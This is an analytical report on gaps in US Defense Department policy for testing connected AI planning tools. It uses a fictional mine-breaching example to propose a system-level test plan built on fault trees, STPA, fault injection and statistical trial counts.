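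Three documents matter most. In 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's AI office, issued a guide to testing AI as part of a larger system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs the operational testing of AI, in which government testers check whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design.

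Only the manual is binding. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Pentagon's test policies are mandatory, while its test guidance is generally optional.

| Document | Binding? | Passage closest to the flaw | Does it oblige anyone to find the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO integration guide | No | Testers should consider how an AI component handles input from other components | No |
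| Operational testing manual | Yes | Testers "will consider each model and the combined outcomes of such models" | Probably, if one program includes both tools |
| Developmental testing guidebook | No | Testers should expect to need evidence that links to other systems work properly | No |

All three were still current in mid-2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a July list from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense), includes the manual and records no change to it. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office still offered the integration guide on its *Testing and Evaluation* web page. The guidebook was still in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* in June.

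### Good advice that nobody has to take

The CDAO guide, much of which the guidebook repeats, has the best instructions for finding the flaw. CDAO recommends testing an AI component alone, adding it to the larger system in steps, and testing again after each step. This is meant to catch "intra-system emergence", behavior that appears only after engineers connect components that worked separately. Testers should include unusual cases and conditions outside the component's training data.

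A tester who followed this advice for the recommender would check what it does with a square of ground it has received no information about. That check would probably expose the flaw in an afternoon, but a program manager short of time can skip it without breaking a rule.

The guidebook also covers separate systems that exchange data. If an AI system will "conduct and control interactions with other linked systems", its testers should expect to need evidence that the connection works properly and does not damage or corrupt the other systems. The mine detector could meet that standard even with its flaw, because its list arrives intact and damages nothing. The guidebook distinguishes four levels of testing, from a single component up to a mission in which several systems work together, and the flaw would show at the mission level. But a mission can involve several program offices, and a guidebook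 cannot require them to work together.

Documentation would not fill the gap. The guidebook recommends data cards, which are short descriptions of a dataset's origin and limits, and the manual requires them. A data card for the detector could note that its training photographs included few plastic mines. But the card describes the data that developers used to build or test the model. It does not accompany each list of mines the detector sends to the recommender, so it could not include how much of the south site the drone had photographed.

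### One system or six

The manual uses stronger language, requiring testers to evaluate an AI model's "interaction with other DoD system components", the performance of the whole system, and the consequences of possible errors. The testers' independent test data, which they withhold from the developers, must represent real operations and allow for erroneous inputs.

If one program office bought all six tools in the breaching example as a single system, its testers would have to run them together. A realistic set of drone flights would include some that turned back early, so the testers would probably find the flaw, although the manual does not specifically require a test with missing data. They could still miss it if they scored only whether the plan looked sensible, because the flawed plan for the south site looked sensible too.

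Now suppose that each tool has its own program office. The duty to test AI models together applies "within the AI-enabled or autonomous DoD system", so each office can satisfy it by testing its own tool. The detector's testers find that its list matches the mines in the photographed ground. The recommender's testers give it lists of mines and find that its arithmetic is correct. The supply planner's testers confirm that it loads enough explosives for three mines. The brigade still attacks in the wrong place, although every office has done what the manual requires.

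The manual defines an AI-enabled system as any "data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that uses AI. That definition fits the detector alone, all six tools together, or the whole of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, so whoever draws the system's boundary decides whether the duty exists. A program manager has good reasons to draw it narrowly, because a larger system takes longer to test and may fail through someone else's fault.

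If the boundary is tight, no one is clearly responsible for testing the whole chain. The Army Test and Evaluation Command could plausibly do it because it already tests many programs. So could the office in charge of a shared data layer, since it can see what passes between the tools. Either would need working copies of the software, which the contracts may not provide. According to the guidebook, the standard contract language on "data" may leave out the data used to train a model, and the language on "software" may leave out the model itself. Standard federal contracts also assume by default that the government will not pay for data.

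The manual usefully tells testers to work with program managers on contracts that give testers access to software emulations and interface control documents, which set out what one component sends another. The detector's document would show that it reports only the mines it finds. A tester who read it alongside the recommender's code could spot the flaw without running either program. But the recommender's testers would need the detector's document, and another office holds the contract that provides it.

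Similar problems arise even with a single tool. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a paper with a contributor from the Pentagon's operational test office, argues that many methods from AI research are inadequate for military programs because separate organizations develop the systems and oversee their purchase. This problem would be much worse with six tools from six companies. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) urged the Air Force to set up department-wide AI test governance "with sufficient authority". For a connected system, that authority would have to include the power to make one program office delay a release that would harm another office's tool.

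### Software outside the AI rules

The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text and images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcome of a series of choices. The Pentagon intended to add both when testing methods matured, but by July 2026, nineteen months after the manual took effect, it had recorded no change to the document.

This exclusion matters more for connected tools than for separate ones, because language models are well suited to passing information between tools. Suppose a language model summarizes the detector's report for the recommender and leaves out a sentence about the drone's weak battery. The manual would not cover the step where that information was lost. The manual is not quite consistent about the exclusion, since it also requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", a term mostly used for false statements by generative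 models.

The simplest tool in the chain, the breaching recommender, may also escape AI-specific testing because it adds and subtracts points by rules that programmers wrote. The guidebook calls such programs procedural AI and leaves them to ordinary software testing, on the grounds that "no unique challenges exist" in predicting a whole system's behavior from that of its components. The breaching example suggests otherwise, because its error is in ordinary code but appears only when that code receives the output of a machine-learning model.

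The manual's definition of AI is broader and includes machines that make recommendations toward goals people have set, so the recommender should qualify. But elsewhere the manual contrasts AI-enabled systems with conventional ones whose logic people code by hand. A program office that wanted to avoid the AI rules could cite that passage, and would then fall under a separate software testing manual, 5000.96.

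The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) sets binding procedures for testing a system against cyberattack during development, whereas the equivalent document for AI is only a guidebook. Giving priority to security makes sense against a capable enemy, but testing against cyberattack does little about failures that involve no attacker, such as two tools interpreting an empty square differently.

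### After an update

Even a thorough test covers only the versions tested. Upgrading the mine detector afterward can make the recommender choose the worse site, as in the example of the east and west sites.

The manual requires the test strategy to identify the measures that testers will have to recheck as the system evolves, for example because of new sensors or a new data feed. The program manager must set criteria for when a change after fielding leads to another operational test. Testers must also record how successive versions of the data and models have changed the inputs and outputs of AI components.

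These duties should catch the problem if one office is responsible for both tools. If each tool has its own office, the detector's testers would confirm that the new version finds more mines, and their office would release it. The recommender's office would have to retest only if it heard about the update and its own criteria covered changes to someone else's software. The manual does not require the detector's office to warn the offices whose tools use its output.

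According to CDAO's guide, an AI component may need retraining when any component it works with is updated. The guide also suggests that two AI components may have to be trained together to be compatible, which would be hard to arrange between companies that compete for the same contracts.

A duty to warn would add little work, but testing after every warning could add a lot. If each of 40 applications changed four times a year, there would be 160 updates, about three a week. No army could hold a field exercise for each one. Most of the retesting would have to be automated, and the manual already tells testers to automate "to the maximum extent possible". Each office would also need a current list of the tools that read its output.

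### Tools that only advise

The Pentagon's best-known AI rule, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), would not help either. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage" targets. The breaching recommender gives an officer a ranking, the officer approves a site, and soldiers fire the guns, so the recommender does not engage targets itself.

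The guidebook describes two reviews for an autonomous weapon. Before formal development, a panel must verify that plans exist to test the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Before fielding, reviewers check that testing was adequate and complete, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Either review might prompt someone to ask what happens when the weapon's data are incomplete. The recommender gets neither review, although a brigade could lose more soldiers to a badly chosen site than to a malfunctioning gun.

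One reason to draw the line at weapons is that an officer can reject bad advice but cannot recall a fired shell. Another is that a panel of senior officials would have little time for each case if it also had to review every planning tool. The first reason is weaker when the officer sees only a score, as in the breaching example.

The guidebook states that any AI-enabled system will be reviewed for compliance with the directive before fielding. This is confusing because the directive is about weapons, and advice to testers cannot extend it to other systems. The manager of a planning tool could reasonably ignore that sentence.

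The directive may also change soon. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous weapons systems" and "agentic warfare". Clearer definitions would help weapons makers, but unless they also widened the directive's scope, they would probably confirm that it does not cover a tool like the recommender.

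In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, on dependable AI in defence, whose first part contains instructions that its staff must follow. JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, so it covers a planning tool even if no weapon is attached to it. It also makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. An officer with several connected tools in one organization could order a test of all of them together, whereas an American program manager usually controls only one. But having the authority to order that test doesn't oblige the officer to order it. If six teams each presented their own tool for approval, a British officer could approve all six without noticing that together they contain the breaching flaw.

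### Fewer overseers

A test that no program is responsible for is most likely to happen if someone above the programs asks for it. GAO reports that in May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a summary of the order, estimates savings of more than $300 million a year.

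The law still requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major defense acquisition programs, which are the most expensive ones. Planning software can cost far less, and the manual would not require DOT&E to review the Army's testing of such a tool unless the office put it on its oversight list. DOT&E wrote the manual, and its staff, now smaller, has the job of extending it to generative AI.

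A November 2025 memo directed the Pentagon to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements so that weapons reach troops sooner. Less oversight need not mean less testing, because an office can run the same tests with fewer approvals. But the overseers may be the only people with a reason to ask for tests that span several programs.

According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memo called for a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and implied that the department would reconsider earlier restraints. The policy covers the use of models rather than their testing, but a company that accepts it presumably cannot stop the military from connecting its model to tools it was never tested with.

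### Does testing cause the delay?

The case for moving faster is strong. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Until a new tool arrives, soldiers keep using the old method, which can mean very heavy losses in a breach. Users also find faults that testers miss, as soldiers did when bad weather affected Maven's algorithms.

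GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it often reveals that a program's plans were unrealistic from the start, though program offices often blame delays on the problems testing finds. GAO recommends testing earlier and more often. Testers should help plan the program, test in repeated rounds, use digital twins (detailed computer models of the real system), and get regular feedback from the people who will use the system.

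The Pentagon's policies largely lacked these practices for the two purchasing routes that account for most of its weapons spending. They covered the practices better for software and urgent purchases, categories that would probably include many AI planning tools. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO finished its draft before the November memo, so it did not assess whether the memo would help.

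Digital twins could be especially useful for connected tools, because testers could connect the recommender to a twin of the detector long before either product was finished. But GAO's practices are designed for developing one product at a time, so a program could adopt all of them and never test its tool with another program's.

Critics worry that the Pentagon will cut testing to save time. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the department would limit the risks to American troops, allies and partners if a new directive "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The letter concerns weapons, but the worry applies at least as much to connected planning tools, because without enough testing, troops may first discover how the tools interact during combat.

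One reason is that the fault may appear rarely. Suppose the breaching flaw changes the choice of site in one breach out of 20. A brigade that conducts three breaches has only about a 14 percent chance of encountering it (1 − 0.95³). Another reason is that the brigade may not recognize the flaw when it does appear. If the attack at the south site fails, the survivors will know that there were more mines than they expected, but not that the north site would have been better or that an empty square on a map caused the mistake. They could plausibly blame the enemy, the weather or the engineers.

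A simulation has neither problem. Testers who place the mines themselves know which site is best. If they run 200 simulated breaches with a realistic mix of complete and incomplete flights, they should see the flaw about ten times, and the chance of never seeing it is less than one in 10,000. Once the tools are connected, such a test might take a few days. That adds little to a schedule of years, so it hardly forces a choice between speed and safety. However, getting six program offices to connect their tools could take much longer.

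Simulations will miss some problems, such as a display that tired soldiers misread. Fielding a system early in exercises is a sensible compromise for finding these problems, and the guidebook recommends releasing a system in phases or to selected users first. Soldiers who used the Army's new network in the Mojave Desert found faults this way without being in combat. Someone then has to act on what soldiers report, which the Army failed to do when Patriot crews gave warnings before 2003.

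## A test plan for the breaching recommender

Suppose one Army test office gets working copies of all six tools in the breaching example, and the authority to hold back any of them. The office knows that each tool passed its own tests, but not that the recommender counts unphotographed ground as clear. Engineers already have methods that could expose this flaw, though each misses something.

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, explain the limits of the two most obvious methods. An end-to-end test, which runs the whole chain from the drone's photographs to the finished plan, can reveal that the plan is bad but not which tool caused the problem. Tests of separate tools cannot detect faults that arise between them. The office should therefore start on paper, where it can find out with little effort which connections are worth testing.

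### Mapping the dependencies

The office draws a map with a point for each tool and an arrow for each kind of data that one tool takes from another. The five obvious arrows run from the detector, the terrain model and the enemy-position estimator to the recommender, and from the recommender to the fires-and-smoke planner and the supply planner. Two more are easy to overlook because they bypass the recommender. The supply planner takes its mine count directly from the detector, and the fires-and-smoke planner takes enemy positions directly from the estimator. If developers corrected the mine count only inside the recommender, the supply planner would still allocate explosives for three mines.

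The map should also show shared inputs. The detector and the estimator both use the drone's photographs, and the terrain model and the supply planner use the same map of roads and ground. All six tools describe locations using the same coordinate grid, so an error in the grid could affect every output.

Design documents list only the connections that somebody intended. Testers can find others by logging every file each tool opens, and by switching off one input at a time to see which outputs change. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020) recommends going further and degrading or removing whole modules in simulation. The study comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon.

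Six tools form 15 pairs, few enough to examine one by one. The Army's 40 applications form 780 pairs, though not all of them exchange data. If each application took data from three others, there would be at most 120 direct connections. Porter and colleagues would rank connections by how likely they are to occur, how much the mission depends on them and how rigid they are. A chain of five automated steps might then get more testing than a two-step chain with a person in the middle, because the person can adapt. Porter and colleagues also predict that testing pairs separately won't be enough, since a change in one tool can pass through a second and affect a third.

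Even a complete map would not reveal the blank-ground flaw, because it would show that the detector's list reaches the recommender but not that the two tools interpret the list differently. It would also omit causes that do not appear in the data, such as training two detectors on the same photographs.

### Working back from a mined lane

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backward to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Here the disaster is vehicles entering a lane full of unexpected mines. This happens only if a mined site ranks first, an officer approves it, and reconnaissance doesn't correct the mistake. Each row below is one sufficient combination of faults.

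| Why a mined site ranks first | Why the officer approves it | Why reconnaissance doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The drone turned back early, and blank ground counts as clear | The screen doesn't show how much ground the drone photographed | Bad weather prevents a second flight |
| The enemy laid mines after the last report | The screen doesn't show the report's age | The patrol went out before the enemy laid them |
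| The detector doesn't recognize a new type of mine | Nothing on the screen looks unusual | Nobody sends a patrol |
| The map grid is shifted | All the symbols match | The patrol uses the same grid and searches the wrong ground |

Most of these combinations need several separate faults, so preventing any one fault would save the vehicles. The shifted grid is different because it causes the bad ranking and also defeats both checks.

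Testers can assign a probability to each event in the tree. Suppose blank ground causes a bad ranking in 5 percent of plans, the officer misses it half the time, and reconnaissance misses it one time in ten. If these chances are independent, 0.25 percent of plans end in a mined lane (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1). A grid error that occurred in 0.5 percent of plans would lead to twice as many mined lanes if both checks always missed it. Comparing the grid with a bridge or road junction on the ground would help with that error, but having more careful officers would not.

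A fault tree contains only the faults that analysts think of. They naturally look for things that break, so they may miss a failure in which nothing breaks, such as the recommender treating a short list of mines as a sign that a site is safe.

### Looking for unsafe instructions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits this kind of flaw better. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies it to a medical robot, explains that the method looks for unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that AI can also create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it.

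Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask whether harm could result from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or ending it too soon. Finally, they ask why a sensible person or a working program might act in any of the harmful ways they found.

An order to attack is unsafe if nobody has observed most of the site. Failing to order a second drone flight is unsafe if the first turned back early. An order that was safe when the drone took its pictures can become unsafe if the enemy lays mines before the attack. The smoke could also end too soon, because a planner who expects three mines may allow too little time to clear fifteen.

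An officer might give the unsafe order because they don't know the drone's battery was weak. The drone's operator knew, but the control diagram has no path for that information to reach the officer. The approval screen must therefore show how much of each site the drone photographed, and testers can check that it does.

*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) applies STPA to a drone whose operator must be able to switch off its AI. The report comes from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a university partnership that works for the Pentagon. The researchers call their analysis a rough sketch, but they explain how it can guide later tests. Each chain of events that leads to a loss supplies starting conditions for a scenario and places to put instruments.

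STPA gives no probabilities, so the office cannot use it to decide which problem to fix first. The fault tree can help with that, but neither method shows what the software actually does.

### Rules for the interfaces

Developers can now write rules for every message that passes between the tools. Each quantity must include its unit, such as pallets or rounds, and each position must name its coordinate grid. Each report must give the time the ground was observed, not the time the file was saved. The detector must send the probability for every possible mine, including those below its threshold.

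The most important rule is that no tool may record unsearched ground as having zero mines. For every square of ground, the detector must report that it found mines, that it searched and found none, or that it did not search. Each message must also identify the drone flight it came from, so that later tools can check whether two reports share a source.

Experience with commercial AI suggests that such rules help but miss many failures. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 failures in systems with several AI components, then injected faults into their own six-component system. In the experiments, strict rules about data types prevented 92 percent of integration failures, such as lost decimal places, but integration failures made up only 16 percent of the original 150. In 22 percent of the original failures, the output had a valid format but the wrong meaning.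 Separate checks on meaning, such as whether a value was plausible, caught 81 percent of these errors in the experiments. The 92 and 81 percent figures come from one test system and don't predict results for military tools, but they are a reason to try both kinds of check.

A successful file transfer is weak evidence that two tools interpret the data the same way. *ARGUS* (2025) describes a Portuguese Army exercise in which soldiers exported a route from a planning tool and loaded it into the software that controls a ground robot. The breaching tools would pass the same test, because the recommender can open the detector's list.

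### Planting faults

Fault injection means deliberately feeding a known error into a system to see how far it spreads. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes a careful way to do this with programs that answer questions from documents. The researchers began with fault-free runs, changed one stage while the program was running, and let every later stage react. Sometimes the later stages absorbed the fault and the answer was still right.

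The Army's testers could do the same with a simulated breach that all six tools had handled correctly. They could delete photographs of one site, replace the current obstacle report with an old one, or shift the map grid by 200 meters. The counts below are illustrative and follow from the design of the fictional tools, not from an experiment.

| Planted fault | Tools that rely on it before the rules | Tools that rely on it after the rules |
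|---|---|---|
| Blank ground at one site | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| Old obstacle report with its true date | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| Old obstacle report with a false, recent date | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Detector uses a different grid, correctly labeled | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| Grid shifted for every tool | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The rules stop a fault when the message contains a sign of it, such as a gap, an old date or a mismatched label. They don't stop false data that looks correct, so the tools also need evidence from outside the message, such as a new photograph or a surveyed landmark.

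*From Logs to Faults* left some fault types out of its final evaluation because they rarely affected the answer. That is reasonable for a study of diagnosis, but a safety test should include them, since a fault that matters in one breach out of a hundred can still kill people. Testers should also plant faults in combination. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes an existing technique that uses records of where data came from to find the smallest combinations of faults that could change a result. The flight number in each message would let testers use this technique on the breaching tools.

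In Paul and Nandy's experiments, an automatic cutoff that disconnected a component after five failures in 30 seconds reduced the average number of components a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. A cutoff that counted only error messages would not have helped the brigade, because the detector never reports an error. Paul and Nandy say the cutoff must also monitor the quality of the output.

Planted faults work best when testers know the right answer, which they often don't for photographs of real ground. They can instead change the input and check whether the answer changes as it should, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, deleting photographs of a site should never raise its score, wherever the mines are.

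Chowdhury and D'Souza applied this method to a railway inspection system in which an object detector passes signs and signals to other models that read them. They added fog, snow and blur to the pictures and recorded which model's output changed. The detector was especially sensitive to fog. One of their rules would be unsafe for mine detection because it requires only that the objects found in a foggy picture be among those found in the clear one. A detector that found nothing in the foggy picture would pass. If fog prevents a mine detector from working, it should report the ground as unsearched.

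When several tools give wrong outputs, testers also need to know which to repair. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulator study by Pan and colleagues that injected errors into modules for detecting objects and estimating position. Their statistical model separates errors that start in a module from those that other modules trigger. With a similar analysis, the office could avoid rebuilding a supply planner whose only problem is that it receives a wrong mine count.

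### How many trials are enough

Planting faults shows what the tools do when something goes wrong, but not how often that will happen. To estimate the failure rate, the office needs end-to-end trials that resemble real use. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of 299 trials in a row without a failure would be just under 5 percent (0.99²⁹⁹). About 300 trials without a failure therefore justify 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent.

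After n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean trials. The statistician Hanley published this shortcut in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* gives it in a warning to surgeons not to treat a clean record as proof of safety.

A system that fails 0.5 percent of the time meets the 1 percent limit, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the office decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs 473 trials. If developers repair the software after a failure, the count should restart, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

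The trials must also be independent. Suppose the office uses 30 pieces of terrain ten times each, and results on the same terrain have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 trials provide only as much information as about 107 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to nearly 3 percent. Rare conditions also need enough trials. If the drone turns back early in a fifth of the trials, only 60 trials cover incomplete flights, and even if none of those fail, the upper limit for incomplete flights is about 5 percent.

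The office has to define failure before it starts testing. A reasonable definition is that the recommender picks a site with at least ten more mines than the best alternative. But a tool that refused to rank any site would never fail by that definition, so the office also needs a limit on unnecessary refusals.

Nobody can stage 300 live brigade attacks, so most trials have to be simulations in which the testers place the mines. Porter and colleagues recommend using fast, simple simulations to find trouble spots, more detailed ones to investigate them, and live exercises to check that the simulations are realistic. The Pentagon lacks some of what this requires. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists shortages of, among other things, realistic command networks for tests, better tools for reconstructing what happened, and staff skilled in software integration and data analysis.

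A first version could be cheap. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center built an unclassified mock program called Operation Safe Passage, in which a vehicle has to help move troops and cargo across a minefield. A Lego robot stands in for the vehicle, and its test results feed back into the design and the test plan. Researchers outside the military could add a few simple planning tools to the same setup and use it to study the blank-ground flaw.

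### Combining conditions

Random trials may miss rare combinations of conditions, so the office should also choose some combinations on purpose. Suppose it varies five conditions: the share of ground photographed, the age of the obstacle report, the quality of the network, the light and the terrain. With four levels of each, there are 1,024 combinations (4⁵).

A well-chosen set of 16 runs covers every pair of levels. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review of such designs, gives the size of the smallest balanced set as the number of levels raised to the number of conditions being combined. With four levels, that is 4², or 16, runs for pairs and 4³, or 64, for groups of three.

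The 16 runs can miss a fault that needs three conditions together. Suppose the recommender uses an old obstacle report when the drone has photographed less than a quarter of a site. It normally rejects reports more than a day old, but its clock stops when the network fails. The wrong mine count then gets into the ranking only if coverage is low, the report is old and the network is down. The 16 runs combine low coverage with an old report exactly once, so they miss the fault if the network is working in that run. They include only a quarter of the possible three-way combinations.

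In studies of ordinary software, some failures appeared only when several conditions combined. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute, reports that a single condition triggered 67 percent of the failures in a NASA database application, one or two conditions triggered 93 percent, and three or fewer triggered 98 percent. In other applications, finding every failure required combinations of four to six conditions. NIST warns that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 percent of bugs or more.

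AI models may behave differently, because fog, low light and a tilted camera can each weaken a detection slightly but cause a miss only in combination. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combination testing assumes most failures involve few conditions, and that earlier uses of the method in deep learning did not predict how conditions interact. Combination testing also covers only the levels the office chooses. If the office tested coverage at 95, 90, 85 and 80 percent, no combination would show what happens at 20 percent.

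At five minutes per simulation, all 1,024 combinations would take one computer about three and a half days, so the office should run them all. Ten conditions would produce more than a million combinations, which would take about ten years, so the office would need to run carefully chosen sets of them instead. None of these runs should count toward the 300 trials, because the testers chose the combinations for variety and not for how often they occur.

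### What to retest after an update

When a tool changes, the office can follow the arrows on its dependency map to see what else the change might affect. A new supply planner requires few other tests because no tool uses its output. A new detector can affect the recommender and both later planners. A new coordinate grid affects all six tools.

The office should keep its trials on file and replay them through the old and new versions. If the new detector reports more mines but the rankings get worse, as happened with the fictional east and west sites, the replay will show the problem before a brigade encounters it. The office should rerun the planted-fault tests after any change in a shared input or in what a field means, and repeat the end-to-end trials if many rankings change.

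Replaying the 300 trials can support the same 1 percent limit for the new version if its developers have not seen the trials. Once developers have used the trials to improve the software, a clean result may show only that they fixed those particular cases.

Some changes to a tool don't look like updates. In one incident that Paul and Nandy describe, a scheduled maintenance job silently switched the model that a search tool used to index documents. The tool began returning irrelevant documents, and another model kept writing fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. Hardware changes can also affect performance, as the Acquisition Innovation Research Center found when it simulated a camera system and changes to the physical parts altered how well the AI classified images. Each tool should therefore report its software version and sensor automatically,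 and the office should compare both with the ones it tested.

Retesting is still hard. Porter and colleagues saw "no clear path forward" to retesting that is thorough, cheap and fast, and recommended matching the amount of retesting to the risk. Automated replays have probably become much cheaper since 2020, but a person still has to judge whether a changed ranking is better or worse.

### Safeguards during use

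The commander's screen should show where the data came from, briefly enough to read in seconds. For the south site, it might show that the drone photographed 20 percent of the ground three hours ago and that the mine count and enemy positions both come from that flight. A complete data log would be useful to investigators, but it would give the commander too much to read.

The recommender should also leave a site unranked if nobody has observed it well enough. With the 80 percent minimum suggested earlier, it would still rank the center site above the north, but it would list the south as unranked and request another flight. As with old target records, the commander should be able to override the minimum and record a reason.

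Reconnaissance should come from a separate source, such as a foot patrol or a ground-penetrating radar. The patrol should confirm its position by a landmark, since a shifted grid would otherwise send it to the wrong place. If the patrol finds mines where the map shows none, its report should suspend the recommendation, not just add one mine to the score.

The office needs to test these safeguards too, with officers who have other work to do. Porter and colleagues warn that overloaded operators stop monitoring a system, and that underused ones get bored and stop paying attention. The office could show provenance on screen to only half the officers, plant some bad plans among many good ones, and compare how many bad plans each group rejects. If the groups do equally well, the display may be too crowded or the officers too busy to use it.

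### What limited use can add

No test plan can cover every interaction. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, observe that failures in connected military systems often appear "at the seams", and that the gap between fielding and testing is growing. The practical response is to limit the damage an undiscovered fault can do and make it more likely that somebody notices the fault.

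Porter and colleagues compare this to the training of doctors, who practice under supervision before they treat patients alone. In exercises, staff could first choose a site without seeing the recommender's output while it logs its recommendation. Later, they could use its rankings, but only for sites that a patrol has also checked. The Army could remove these limits one at a time as evidence accumulates.

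Exercises can reveal rare faults that the trials would probably miss. A fault that appears in one plan out of 1,000 has about a 26 percent chance of showing up in 300 trials, but an 86 percent chance of showing up in 2,000 uses during exercises. Someone still has to recognize the fault, which is hard when the output looks normal. In the incidents Paul and Nandy reported, crashes took an average of 12 minutes to detect, while silent failures took 4.2 days.

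Monitoring can also look for patterns that no single plan would reveal, even if the office doesn't know where any of the mines were. If the recommender compares three sites each time and photo coverage has no effect on the ranking, it should choose the least photographed site about a third of the time, or in about 20 of 60 recommendations. If it chooses that site in 30 of 60, the office should suspect that missing data is raising scores.

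### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The office might claim that a brigade using the recommender together with separate reconnaissance will choose a badly mined site over a much better one in fewer than 1 percent of plans. This claim would apply only in daylight and against familiar types of minefield.

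| Premise | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The office has identified the main hazards | Dependency map, fault tree and STPA | A hazard nobody thought of |
| Missing, old or mismatched data cannot change a ranking unnoticed | Interface rules and planted faults | False data that looks correct |
| The tools rarely choose a badly mined site | 300 clean, independent trials | Trials that don't resemble war |
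| Officers notice and reject bad plans | Tests with planted errors | Fatigue or pressure to hurry |
| The brigade is using the version that the office tested | Automatic version checks and retests | A change that nobody recorded |

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that a case like this can give high confidence only if its authors searched for hazards systematically. The office has done so, and the trials or exercises might still reveal a hazard it missed. The premise that the trials resemble war is weaker, because the enemy can deliberately make it false.

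Suppose the enemy learns to hide mines from the detector and does so at a tenth of the sites that brigades attack, and the recommender chooses badly in 30 percent of those cases. That alone produces a failure rate of 3 percent, three times the claimed limit, even if the tools never failed in 300 trials. More trials of the same kind would not reveal this problem. The office could hire engineers who understand the detector to design minefields that might defeat it, but they would be guessing at what a real enemy will do. The approval should therefore state when it lapses, for example when a patrol finds a type of mine that the trials did not include.
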